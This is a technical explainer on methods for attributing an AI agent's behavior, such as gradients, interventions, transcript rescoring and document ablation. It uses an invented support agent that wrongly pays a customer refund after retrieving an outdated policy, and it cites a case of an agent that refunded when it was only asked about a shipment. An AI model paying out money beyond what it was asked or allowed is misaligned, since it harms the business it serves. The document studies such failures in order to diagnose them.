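# Attributing an AI agent's behavior across sampled tokens, retrieval and tool calls

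## What does it mean to attribute an agent's behavior, and where do gradients stop?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writing text, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and reading the results until it produces a final answer. Attributing an agent's behavior means measuring how much the parts of its input, or the steps of its run, influenced an outcome. The outcome is often an error, but it need not be. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) describes a customer who asks an agent about a delayed shipment and gets a refund instead. Nothing crashed and the customer may well be pleased, so a search for a faulty step finds nothing. The paper's method traced the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had scored well.

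For a neural network that makes a single prediction, researchers often answer such questions with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. This works as long as every operation between input and output has a useful derivative. Most of the arithmetic operations in an agent's run do, but the few exceptions occur where the agent chooses a search query, receives a document or pays out money.

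### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as integers. Given a sequence of tokens, one pass through the network (a forward pass) computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities,

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability spreads. A sampler draws one token at random from this distribution and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence.

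*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent builds on this. A program around the model sends it a prompt, and the model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one user request. The old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one, so whatever the agent has written or read remains an input to everything that follows. The exception, which matters for attribution, is that when the conversation grows too long for the model, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the model no longer works from the full history.

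Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the full record of one run, the trajectory, as a series of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome score. In symbols,

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, o_1, \; \dots, \; s_n, a_n, o_n, \; y).$$

The state $s_k$ is the model's full input at step $k$, consisting of instructions, tool descriptions and message history. The action $a_k$ is the text the model then samples from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$. The tool returns $o_k$. Finally, the investigator uses the trajectory to compute an outcome score $y$, a number between 0 and 1 that records whether the behavior under study occurred. A step can be any unit of the trajectory, down to a sentence of reasoning.

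### A support agent and a wrongful refund

The later calculations use an invented case. A support agent receives a message from a customer who is not entitled to a refund. The message either contains an urgent sentence, such as "I need this money back today" (X=1), or does not (X=0). The agent samples a search query, and the query's wording determines whether the search fetches an outdated refund policy (M=1) or the current one (M=0). The agent then samples "refund" or "escalate", and a tool carries out the decision.

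| Message | Policy fetched | Chance of fetching it | Chance of a refund after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=1, pressing sentence | M=1, outdated | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| X=1, pressing sentence | M=0, current | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X=0, no such sentence | M=1, outdated | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| X=0, no such sentence | M=0, current | 0.8 | 0.05 |

With the sentence, the refund rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Without it, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. In the recorded run, the customer wrote the sentence (X=1), the search fetched the outdated policy (M=1) and the agent paid a refund ($y=1$).

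### Gradients within one forward pass

Inside a single forward pass, gradient attribution is on firm ground. The model represents each input token as a vector, its embedding, and the logit $f(x)$ of a chosen output token is a function of those vectors. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and delivers $\partial f / \partial x_i$ for every input token $i$. As *GrAInS* (2025) notes, this plain gradient can saturate: a token may have pushed the output up to a plateau, and on the plateau the slope is close to zero. Integrated Gradients, a widely used refinement, therefore adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x_0$ to the real input:

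$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For a smooth enough function, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, the change in output between baseline and input. This property is called completeness. Choosing a baseline is awkward for ordinary language models because they never learn a token that represents an absence of information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models have not learned to treat zero vectors or padding tokens that way.

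Generated text makes attribution harder because each token the model writes becomes an input to the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If we attribute "noir" to all the text before it, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est". If we hold those French words fixed and consider only the prompt, the credit goes to "black". Across 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%. The question also shaped that earlier output, so the 25% doesn't capture all of its influence.

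The refund case has the same structure, with a search in the middle. An investigator can compute gradients from the logit of "refund" at the agent's last decision back to the customer's message and the policy text, which are both in the context. The resulting map reflects the pressing sentence's influence once the outdated policy has been fetched, when the refund probability is 0.8 with the sentence and 0.5 without it. The map does not include the sentence's effect on the search, where it made the outdated policy three times as likely to turn up, because the derivative cannot continue from the policy text back through the search and the query to the message.

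### Three places where the gradient breaks

The query and the decision are both sampled text, and sampling is the first obstacle for gradients. A sampler that reuses the same random numbers is a deterministic function. According to *DiFR* (2025), most inference software uses Gumbel-max sampling, which adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum. If the noise is held fixed, a small change in the logits nearly always leaves the chosen token the same, but a large enough change selects a different one. The sampled token is therefore a piecewise constant function of the logits, with zero gradient nearly everywhere.

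The average outcome over many runs changes smoothly with the probabilities, but averaging the slopes of the individual runs still gives the wrong number. Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*, work this through for a coin that comes up 1 with probability $p$. The program draws a number $\omega$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if $\omega \ge 1-p$. For the recorded run's decision, $p$ is 0.8, so the agent refunds whenever $\omega$ is at least 0.2. If $\omega$ was 0.57, raising $p$ to 0.801 moves the threshold to 0.199 and changes nothing, so the slope in this run is zero, as it is in almost every other run. But the refund rate is $p$ itself, so its slope with respect to $p$ is 1. The discrepancy comes from the one run in a thousand in which $\omega$ falls between 0.199 and 0.2. In such a run the output jumps from 0 to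 1, which accounts for the entire 0.001 change in the average, but differentiating run by run leaves these jumps out.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general condition for swapping the derivative and the average: the outcome must vary continuously with the parameter for every value of the noise. Running the agent twice with fresh noise, at slightly different settings, and dividing the difference in outcomes by the size $\varepsilon$ of the change doesn't help much either. The variance of that estimate grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as Arya and colleagues note, so the small changes needed for accuracy also make the estimate very noisy.

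Retrieval breaks the gradient even without randomness. In a typical system, formalized in *Gumbel Reranking* (2025), a scoring model gives each candidate document $d_i$ a score $w_i$ for the query, and only the $k$ highest-scoring documents reach the language model. Suppose $k$ is 1, an outdated policy scores 0.71 and the current one scores 0.70. Lowering the first score by 0.005 has no effect, but lowering it by 0.02 replaces the outdated policy with the current one in the agent's context. Some retrieval systems also weight the chosen documents by their scores, and a gradient passes through those weights. But Gong, Sun and Li (2026) observe in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* that this gradient only helps the system reweight documents it has already selected and gives no direct signal about which ones to select. An agent that pastes the top results into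 its context doesn't have even this gradient. A designer can avoid the jump by replacing documents with compressed vectors, as in *CLaRa* (2025), which makes selection differentiable and lets the retriever and generator train together, but this doesn't help an investigator whose agent has already called an ordinary search engine.

The same top-$k$ operation occurs inside some language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. On one such model, Nguyen measured how far Integrated Gradients missed completeness. When the router could change its picks along the path from baseline to input, the median error was 56% at 20 integration steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. With the picks frozen, the error fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The rankings were still informative. On 91% of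 targets, removing tokens in the order the attribution gave hurt the output more than removing them at random.

Backpropagation stops most clearly at code and outside services. The refund tool takes a string, such as an order number and an amount, changes a row in a company's database and returns another string. No order number is infinitesimally different from another. The investigator often cannot see the service's code, which would have no useful derivative anyway. Investigators therefore cannot backpropagate through the tool, but they can still estimate some gradients. Schulman and colleagues showed that if a sampled step lies between the parameter and the tool, an unbiased estimate needs only the outcomes that runs produce, even if the tool is discontinuous or entirely unknown. Such estimates usually have higher variance.

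### Gradients for training and gradients for explanation

Much of what engineers write about gradients and tool calls concerns the model's weights, but it can easily be misread as a claim about what caused the agent's behavior. When developers train an agent by reinforcement learning, they adjust the weights so that actions that led to good outcomes become more likely. The update uses the gradient of the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Tool results come from outside the model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says they must contribute exactly zero to the loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a training method for agents that query databases, follows the same rule, explaining that the model would otherwise learn to predict the rows the database returned and be rewarded for memorizing them.

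That zero affects how training assigns credit for the model's choices, and it doesn't measure influence. In *ReToolSQL*, the tool results stay in the context, where later turns can use them. In the refund case, the masked text is the policy document, which raises the refund probability from 0.1 to 0.8 when the pressing sentence is present. Attribution uses the derivative with respect to the inputs, with the weights held fixed, so the policy text can receive a large score. The breaks described above affect both kinds of gradient, because any derivative that passes through a sampled token or a search meets the same flat steps.

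### Interventions

Where derivatives fail, one can still change something and see what happens. The structural causal model, a formalism associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes this precise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, define it for language models as a set of variables, each given by an equation

$$V_n = f_n(\mathrm{PA}(V_n), U_n),$$

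where $\mathrm{PA}(V_n)$ are the variable's direct causes ("parents") and $U_n$ is noise from outside the system. Once the noise is fixed, everything else follows. One way to write the refund agent in this form, with $U_M$ and $U_R$ drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, is:

- $M = 1$ if $U_M < 0.2 + 0.4X$, and 0 otherwise;
- $R = 1$ (refund) if $U_R < r(X, M)$, and 0 otherwise, where $r$ is the last column of the table;
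- $y = R$, since the tool does what the agent tells it.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Writing do(M=0) means deleting the first equation and setting M to 0, as if someone had removed the outdated policy from the search index. Intervening requires no derivatives, so it works the same way whether an equation stands for a neural network or a payment service.

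Intervening on a run can give a different estimate from comparing groups of old transcripts. Suppose half of all messages contain the pressing sentence. The refund rate is 0.725 among runs that happened to fetch the outdated policy and about 0.067 among the rest, a gap of 0.66. Forcing the outdated policy on every run gives a rate of 0.65, and forcing the current one gives 0.075, a gap of 0.575. Comparing transcripts overstates the policy's effect because the pressing sentence makes both the bad search and the refund more likely. For the sentence itself, both methods give refund rates of 0.52 with it and 0.14 without it, because nothing else in the model influences whether the customer writes it.

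Agents are unusually well suited to this sort of experiment because an investigator can often run them again. Shah lists five operations on a step: redrawing the action from the same policy, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the context, and switching to a different model from that step on. After each operation, the agent continues from the altered state, and repeated runs give a distribution of outcomes.

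### Four questions that sound alike

"Why did the agent issue the refund?" may be a question about inputs. If so, the natural way to answer it is to compare the refund rate with and without the pressing sentence in the message. Including the sentence raises the rate by 0.38.

The question may instead be which step was responsible, and the most obvious step is often the wrong answer. Shah calls it a category error to blame the call that issued the refund, because that call mechanically carries out a decision the agent had already made. Even careful rules for finding the responsible step can disagree. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, built a four-step artificial agent with a known causal structure and compared two such rules on 60 runs. One rule selects the step at which the outcome became inevitable, which was always the final tool call. The other selects the step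 whose own action made the difference, which was the earlier retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, which seems right, but a claim about "the step that caused it" is then incomplete unless the writer specifies which of the two meanings they intend.

A developer deciding what to fix usually cares about rates, such as how often the agent would refund wrongly if the outdated policy were gone. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) recommend this perspective for written reasoning in general, and study distributions over many runs rather than single runs. The customer's bank or a court may care about only one run. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) explain this difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both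 that the drug can cause diabetes and that it did so in their own cases. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and found the individual claim unproven in both test cases it examined.

Dawid and Musio observe that the individual question is strange because no event is missing from the record. The patient took the drug and fell ill, just as the customer wrote the sentence and the agent paid. We don't know only whether the first event caused the second, and no number of fresh runs can settle that alone, because each has fresh noise. The refund rates measure how often each result occurs, but not which draws of the noise produce it. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two structural causal models can predict the same result for every possible intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular run. To say whether this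 refund would have gone out without the pressing sentence, we have to know, or assume, exactly how the sampler turned its random numbers into words.

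## What can a recorded transcript show without rerunning the agent?

Often the log is all that remains of an agent's run. If the agent issued a refund, for example, running it again could send a second payment, and the search index it used may have changed. An investigator who has the model can still use recorded-transcript scoring, which feeds the recorded text back through the model and computes the probability the model assigns to each token it wrote. This samples nothing and calls no tools. The outputs of the sampler, the search and the payment service are constants in the recorded text, so the investigator can compute gradients of these probabilities without differentiating through those components.

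Scoring measures how earlier text changed the probability of particular later words, given everything the agent wrote and received in between. This is narrower than what people usually want to learn from it.

### Scoring text that already exists

Let $x$ be everything in the transcript before the span to explain, and let $y_1, \dots, y_L$ be the tokens of that span. The score is the span's log-probability,

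$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

One forward pass over the transcript produces every term, because the model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it. If an earlier word changes, the model's internal representations of the intermediate text can change, but the recorded tokens stay fixed, even where the model would now predict different ones. In an ordinary model, $F$ is therefore a smooth function of the embeddings of all earlier tokens, and backpropagation can run from the agent's decision back to the customer's message.

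*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's library Captum uses the summed log-probability as its target when a user supplies the output text. The lookup that turns a token into an embedding has no derivative, so Captum takes the gradient at the embeddings and combines their dimensions into one score per token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the probabilities are easy to obtain from a model running locally, but not from a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Computing gradients also requires the model's weights, so if an agent is built on a closed model, only the model's developer can use most of these methods.

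The simplest score compares two probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues define the attribution of a response $r$ to one token of a prompt $p$ as

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ without token } \mu)}.$$

A positive value means that the token made the response more likely. The comparison case, without the token, can be defined in several ways. Shilpika and colleagues average over every possible token in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. An investigator can also delete the text or replace it, and Miglani and colleagues recommend a replacement that keeps the text natural. For example, removing "Palm" from the city name "Palm Coast" leaves a place name that doesn't exist, which may itself affect the model's response. Replacing the whole name with another city avoids this.

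In the refund case, the natural replacement for the outdated policy is the current one, which the search would otherwise have returned. With the pressing sentence and the outdated policy both in context, as in the recorded run, the refund probability was 0.8. Removing the sentence lowers the probability to 0.5, so the sentence's score is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. Replacing the policy instead lowers it to 0.1, so the document's score is $\ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08$. Both scores are correct, but neither includes the sentence's effect on the search, where it raised the chance of fetching the outdated policy from 0.2 to 0.6.

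### What the score holds fixed

Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes an attribution should include an "attribution contract" that states five things: the model score under study, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generated it, and the features that may receive credit. One of Nguyen's hypothetical cases shows why the contract is needed.

A practitioner finds a made-up fact in a model's summary of a document and attributes the false token to all the preceding text, both the document and the summary so far. Most of the credit goes to the few words of the summary just before the error, and little goes to the document. The practitioner concludes that the document played no part and that the model invented the fact from its own earlier words. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The preceding words did make the false token predictable, but to learn which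 part of the document led to the error, the practitioner has to hold the summary so far fixed and attribute the token only to the document. The choice affects the repair, because the first attribution points to how the model generates text and the second to a passage in the source.

Making the earlier output ineligible for credit also reorders the prompt tokens. On 120 factual questions, Nguyen found a correlation of 0.63 between the rankings of prompt tokens before and after this change, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same. The ranking also depends on which number is being explained. When Nguyen switched between a token's logit, probability and log-probability, the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. One reason is that a word that raises the logits of all candidate tokens equally gets credit when the raw logit is explained but none when the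 log-probability is, because the log-probability depends only on differences between logits.

An agent's transcript also includes whatever the tools returned, so it contains even more text that can absorb credit. If the policy document is eligible in the refund case, its 2.08 is much larger than the message's 0.47, and a reader could easily commit a version of the same fallacy by concluding that the customer's wording was a minor factor.

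Assigning credit only to the source document still misses the document's indirect effect, where it shaped the early part of the summary and that part led to the error.

### Passing credit back through the model's own words

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover that route by chaining attributions together. The usual way to attribute a long answer to its prompt is to score every generated token against all earlier text, throw away the scores that fall on generated text, and add up the rest. Their method, CAGE, keeps the part that others throw away. It starts from a table $T$ in which $T_{ij}$ is the direct influence of token $j$ on token $i$, computed with any existing attribution method. It then sets negative entries to zero and rescales each row to sum to 1:

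$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}.$$

Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the influence that passes through one intermediate token, and each further multiplication adds another intermediate token. The total over all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because tokens can influence only later tokens.

Suppose the refund agent's decision draws 0.2 of its weight from the pressing sentence, 0.7 from the policy and 0.1 from the agent's own search query. The query in turn draws 0.6 of its weight from the pressing sentence and 0.4 from the rest of the message. CAGE traces the query's 0.1 back to the message, which raises the sentence's total to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. The policy's 0.7 stays with the policy, because CAGE's graph has incoming links only for text that the model generated, and the policy came from a search tool. An investigator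 could add a link by measuring the probability the model assigns to the policy's wording, but this would show how predictable the text is and wouldn't explain why the search returned it.

There is no such gap within a stretch of the model's own reasoning, and the evidence for chaining there is good. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods to fill the table. One test used math problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured how many of the relevant sentences received within 50% of an equal share of the credit. CAGE beat simple addition in 17 of 20 comparisons, and by 40% on average. They also ran deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked sentences first and track how quickly the recorded answer becomes improbable. CAGE did better in all 120 of these comparisons, with smaller average gains of 11 to 16%.

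The method can't identify text that made an outcome less likely, because it discards negative scores. When Walker and Ewetz kept them, the signs kept flipping along the chain and the totals grew extremely large. This matters for agents because an investigator may well want to know which instruction made a refund less likely, even though the agent issued it.

The matrix step takes almost no compute, but filling the table takes a lot because the underlying method has to run for every generated token. With Integrated Gradients at the 20 steps that Walker and Ewetz used, a 500-token answer requires 10,000 gradient computations.

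### Slopes and removals

CAGE also inherits the errors of whatever method fills its table. Plain gradients, for instance, understate the effect of removing text when the network's response is saturated. If a unit has the S-shaped response $1/(1+e^{-a})$ and masking a sentence moves its input $a$ from 4 to 0, the output falls from 0.98 to 0.50, a drop of 0.48. The slope at $a = 4$ is only 0.018, so the gradient estimate of the drop is $4 \times 0.018$, or about 0.07.

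One remedy is to add information about curvature. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), the score of token $i$ for a single target token $x_T$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\bigl(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\bigr).$$

Here $S_i$ measures the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, which can be large even where the slope is near zero. The full matrix of these derivatives, the Hessian, is too big to write down, so the method estimates the part it needs by multiplying the Hessian with random vectors. The term $I_i$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far masking token $i$ moves the model's next-token distribution. The factor $M_T[i]$ estimates how much information attention carries from token $i$ to the target, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights, both 0.5 by default.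 All the terms are nonnegative, so HETA, like CAGE, cannot mark text that opposed the outcome.

Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beats nine other methods by wide margins, but some of their figures cannot be right as described. One measure subtracts the share of attribution that falls on irrelevant text from the share that falls on relevant evidence. The shares sum to 1, so the result cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports HETA scores between 4.25 and 5.10. The running time is also puzzling. The algorithm requires a masked forward pass and several Hessian products for every input token, and the paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens on one GPU. That would mean more than 1,100 masked passes per second through a model with six billion parameters, before counting any Hessian products, which is far more than one such GPU can do. Curvature probably helps where gradients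 saturate, but these results don't establish how much.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, take a more direct approach and measure the removal itself. They run the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt $x_1$ and once with a copy $x_0$ in which an end-of-sequence token replaces every token under study. The quantity to explain is the measured difference

$$\Delta F = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y).$$

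A single backward pass then divides $\Delta F$ among the tokens. It works like backpropagation, except that at each operation it uses the slope of the straight line between the two observed values, called a secant, in place of the derivative. For the S-shaped unit above, the secant slope is 0.48/4 = 0.12, which reproduces the drop exactly. Where two changing quantities multiply each other, as attention weights $P$ and the values $V$ that they weight do, the method splits the joint part of the change equally:

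$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar V,$$

where the bars denote averages over the two runs. At the input, token $i$ receives the product of its accumulated slope $m_i$ and the change in its embedding, $A_i = \langle m_i, \Delta e_i \rangle$. These scores sum to $\Delta F$, and negative ones identify text that made the response less likely.

The equal split matters in the refund case too. Removing both the pressing sentence and the outdated policy lowers the refund probability from 0.8 to 0.05, a total log drop of $\ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.77$. Their separate scores of 0.47 and 2.08 add up to only 2.55, because the sentence has a larger proportional effect when the agent is reading the current policy. Averaging over the two possible orders of removal gives the sentence 0.58 and the policy 2.19, which sum to 2.77. DeltaTrace splits the change inside each operation of the network, so it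 might divide the total somewhat differently, but its scores would also add up to the full 2.77.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. It had the best result of seven methods on the deletion test in 10 of the tasks. In tasks where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, its top-ranked tokens recovered 88% of the relevant text, against 77% for FlashTrace, an earlier method. It did less well when a prompt asked for eight separate facts at once. There it found only 14% of the evidence within the allowed number of tokens, which was still more than FlashTrace found, but FlashTrace beat it on the deletion test. Each attribution takes only two forward runs and one backward pass, however many tokens or documents are being scored, and took about 0.7 seconds per example in their timing test. Of the gradient-like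 methods here, DeltaTrace seems the best for finding out how the presence of some text affected a recorded answer.

### Which retrieved document mattered?

Documents are easy to remove whole, and removing them requires no gradients at all. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the procedure behind ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and Madry had helped to develop a year earlier. The investigator divides the context into $n$ sources, such as sentences or documents, and drops each one with probability one half. A forward pass then gives the probability of the original response with the remaining sources. After repeating this for many random subsets, the investigator fits a linear formula that predicts the result from the list of sources present:

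$$\hat f(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i, \qquad v_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

This formula is the "surrogate", a simple stand-in for the model, and the weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. In practice, the fit uses the log-odds of the response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suit a linear formula better than probabilities do. ContextCite also makes the fit sparse, meaning it favors weights of exactly zero, on the assumption that most sources don't matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 subsets, each requiring one forward pass.

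Pramanik and colleagues criticize ContextCite as sensitive to redundancy. They don't report a test of this, but a small calculation shows how redundancy causes problems. Suppose the search returned two copies of the outdated policy. The refund probability is 0.8 with either copy or both, and 0.1 with neither. Removing one copy at a time changes nothing, so a method that tests sources individually would give both a score of zero. If random subsets are removed instead, each copy raises the probability by 0.7 when the other is absent, which happens half the time, so the best linear fit to the probabilities gives each a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This correctly shows that both copies matter, but it also predicts that deleting one would cut the refund probability by 0.35, when it would actually stay at 0.8.

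More copies make the problem worse. With five, a given copy matters only when the other four are all missing, so its weight falls to 0.7 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.04. A sparse fit might set all five weights to zero even though the copies together account for the entire rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Near-duplicates are common in company document stores, so it is sensible to group similar documents and remove each group as a unit. DeltaTrace masks all the selected sources at once, so it at least starts from their full joint effect.

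Repeating the ablations for every response is expensive, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed their newer method, AT2, to avoid this. It relies on attention weights, which record how much each part of a transformer, called an attention head, draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights over all heads produces good attributions for some models and poor ones for others, apparently because many heads do work that has little to do with the content of the answer. AT2 learns a separate coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$ and scores source $s_i$ as

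$$w_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source, averaged over the response. The coefficients come from training on real ablations: 32 for each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 forward passes in total. After that, an attribution takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Compared with running 32 ablations per response, the training pays for itself after about 2,000 attributions. A company that monitors a busy agent would reach this number quickly, but someone investigating a single incident would not.

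In tests on summaries, question answering and written reasoning, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new surrogate with many ablations. Coefficients learned from general instructions also carried over to specific tasks. Models were more accurate on questions that combine facts from two passages when Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages AT2 ranked highest, so the rankings evidently identify text that the model can use. AT2 does not solve the redundancy problem, because it still predicts the effect of removing several sources by adding up their separate scores, and a sum cannot represent a case where either of two copies is enough.

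### Attribution on agent benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions without calling any tools. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using an agent's recorded transcripts, feature attribution and having a second model read them for mistakes. They conclude that only the second method can reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run.

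The main experiment used 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench. A GPT-5 judge, which was not told whether a run had succeeded, checked each run's log for six kinds of problem. The clearest warning sign was inconsistent state tracking, where the agent's understanding of the situation stops matching the facts. Runs with this problem succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The reported rates imply that it appeared in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper's summary of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes.

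Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the judge's six flags. They then used SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, to rank the flags by importance. Intent alignment, meaning whether the agent's actions fit the user's goal, ranked slightly ahead of state tracking. Like any ranking based on averages over 50 runs, this one could not show where a particular run went wrong. SHAP was applied only to the flags, not to the agent's transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show how well DeltaTrace or AT2 would do on the same logs.

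The flags also show only correlations. The judge found incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), but this doesn't mean that incorrect tool calls help an agent book flights. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag catches minor, recoverable errors, and that agents attempting more complex tool use may trigger it more often. A judge's reading is useful for finding steps to investigate, but the investigator still has to find out whether those steps changed anything.

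### Reading a document and having fetched it

All the document scores in this section measure the effect of *reading* a document, by comparing the probability of the agent's recorded words with and without it in context. A developer deciding whether to delete an old policy from the index needs to know the effect of *fetching* it, that is, how the run would have differed if the search had returned something else. The two effects are the same in the refund example, because the agent decides immediately after reading the policy, but they differ in most real runs.

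Rescoring a transcript can understate a document's influence when the agent's notes repeat what the document said. Suppose the agent wrote "The policy allows this refund" before making its decision. If the investigator masks the policy but leaves the note, the refund probability might fall only from 0.8 to 0.75. The document's score would then be $\ln(0.8/0.75) = 0.06$ instead of 2.08, even though the agent would never have written the note without the document. An agent that found nothing useful might also have searched again or asked the customer a question, and rescoring can't show what it would have written.

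Nguyen makes the same distinction for attribution in general. To test an attribution to the prompt, an investigator should change the prompt and rescore the original text, because generating new text measures something different. The deletion tests above follow this rule, so a method can pass all of them and still predict poorly what the agent would have done. To measure the effect of fetching a document, the investigator has to replace the search result and let the agent continue from there.

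Scoring the recorded transcript can also partly explain why the search returned this document, because the agent wrote the search query and the query is in the log. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one query leads to each policy. The pressing sentence raised the probability of the recorded query from 0.2 to 0.6, which gives a score of $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$. Adding the 0.47 from the decision gives 1.57 for everything the agent wrote, which means the recorded path was 4.8 times as likely with the sentence as without it (0.48 against 0.10).

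The refund itself was only 3.7 times as likely with the sentence, at 0.52 against 0.14. The difference comes from refunds that the agent pays after reading the *current* policy, which have a probability of 0.04 with or without the sentence and do not appear in the recorded run. The discrepancy is small here but can be enormous with real queries. If the customer wrote "I need this money back today" and the agent searched for "refund needed today", that exact query would be very unlikely without the sentence. The sentence would therefore receive a huge score, even though the agent might otherwise have searched for "refund rules" and received the same outdated policy. To find out how much the sentence changed the chance of a refund, the investigator must also consider the other queries the agent could have written.

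## Can a score-function estimator carry credit past a sampled step?

A score-function estimator accounts for those other queries by running the agent many times and letting it sample a query in each run. The estimator multiplies each run's final outcome by the gradient of the log-probability of everything the agent wrote. Averaged over runs, these products give the derivative of the refund rate, including the part that passes through the search. This method, also called REINFORCE, underlies most reinforcement learning for language models, so nearly all the experience with it comes from training. It can also be used to explain behavior, but the explanation is weaker than the mathematics suggests.

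### Moving the derivative onto the probabilities

Suppose a step takes the value $a$ with probability $p_\theta(a)$ and leads to the outcome $f(a)$, where $\theta$ is some quantity the investigator could vary. The average outcome is $\sum_a p_\theta(a) f(a)$, and its derivative is $\sum_a f(a)\nabla_\theta p_\theta(a)$. Running the agent can't estimate this sum directly, because its terms aren't weighted by how often each value occurs. But $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and substituting this restores the weights:

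$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(a)] = \sum_a p_\theta(a)\, f(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is an average over ordinary runs. It uses the outcome's value but not its derivative, so the outcome can jump from 0 to 1. Only the probabilities have to change smoothly, and the softmax ensures that they do. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) adds a term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f]$ for outcomes that also depend on $\theta$ directly. An outcome score that only records whether the agent paid has no such term.

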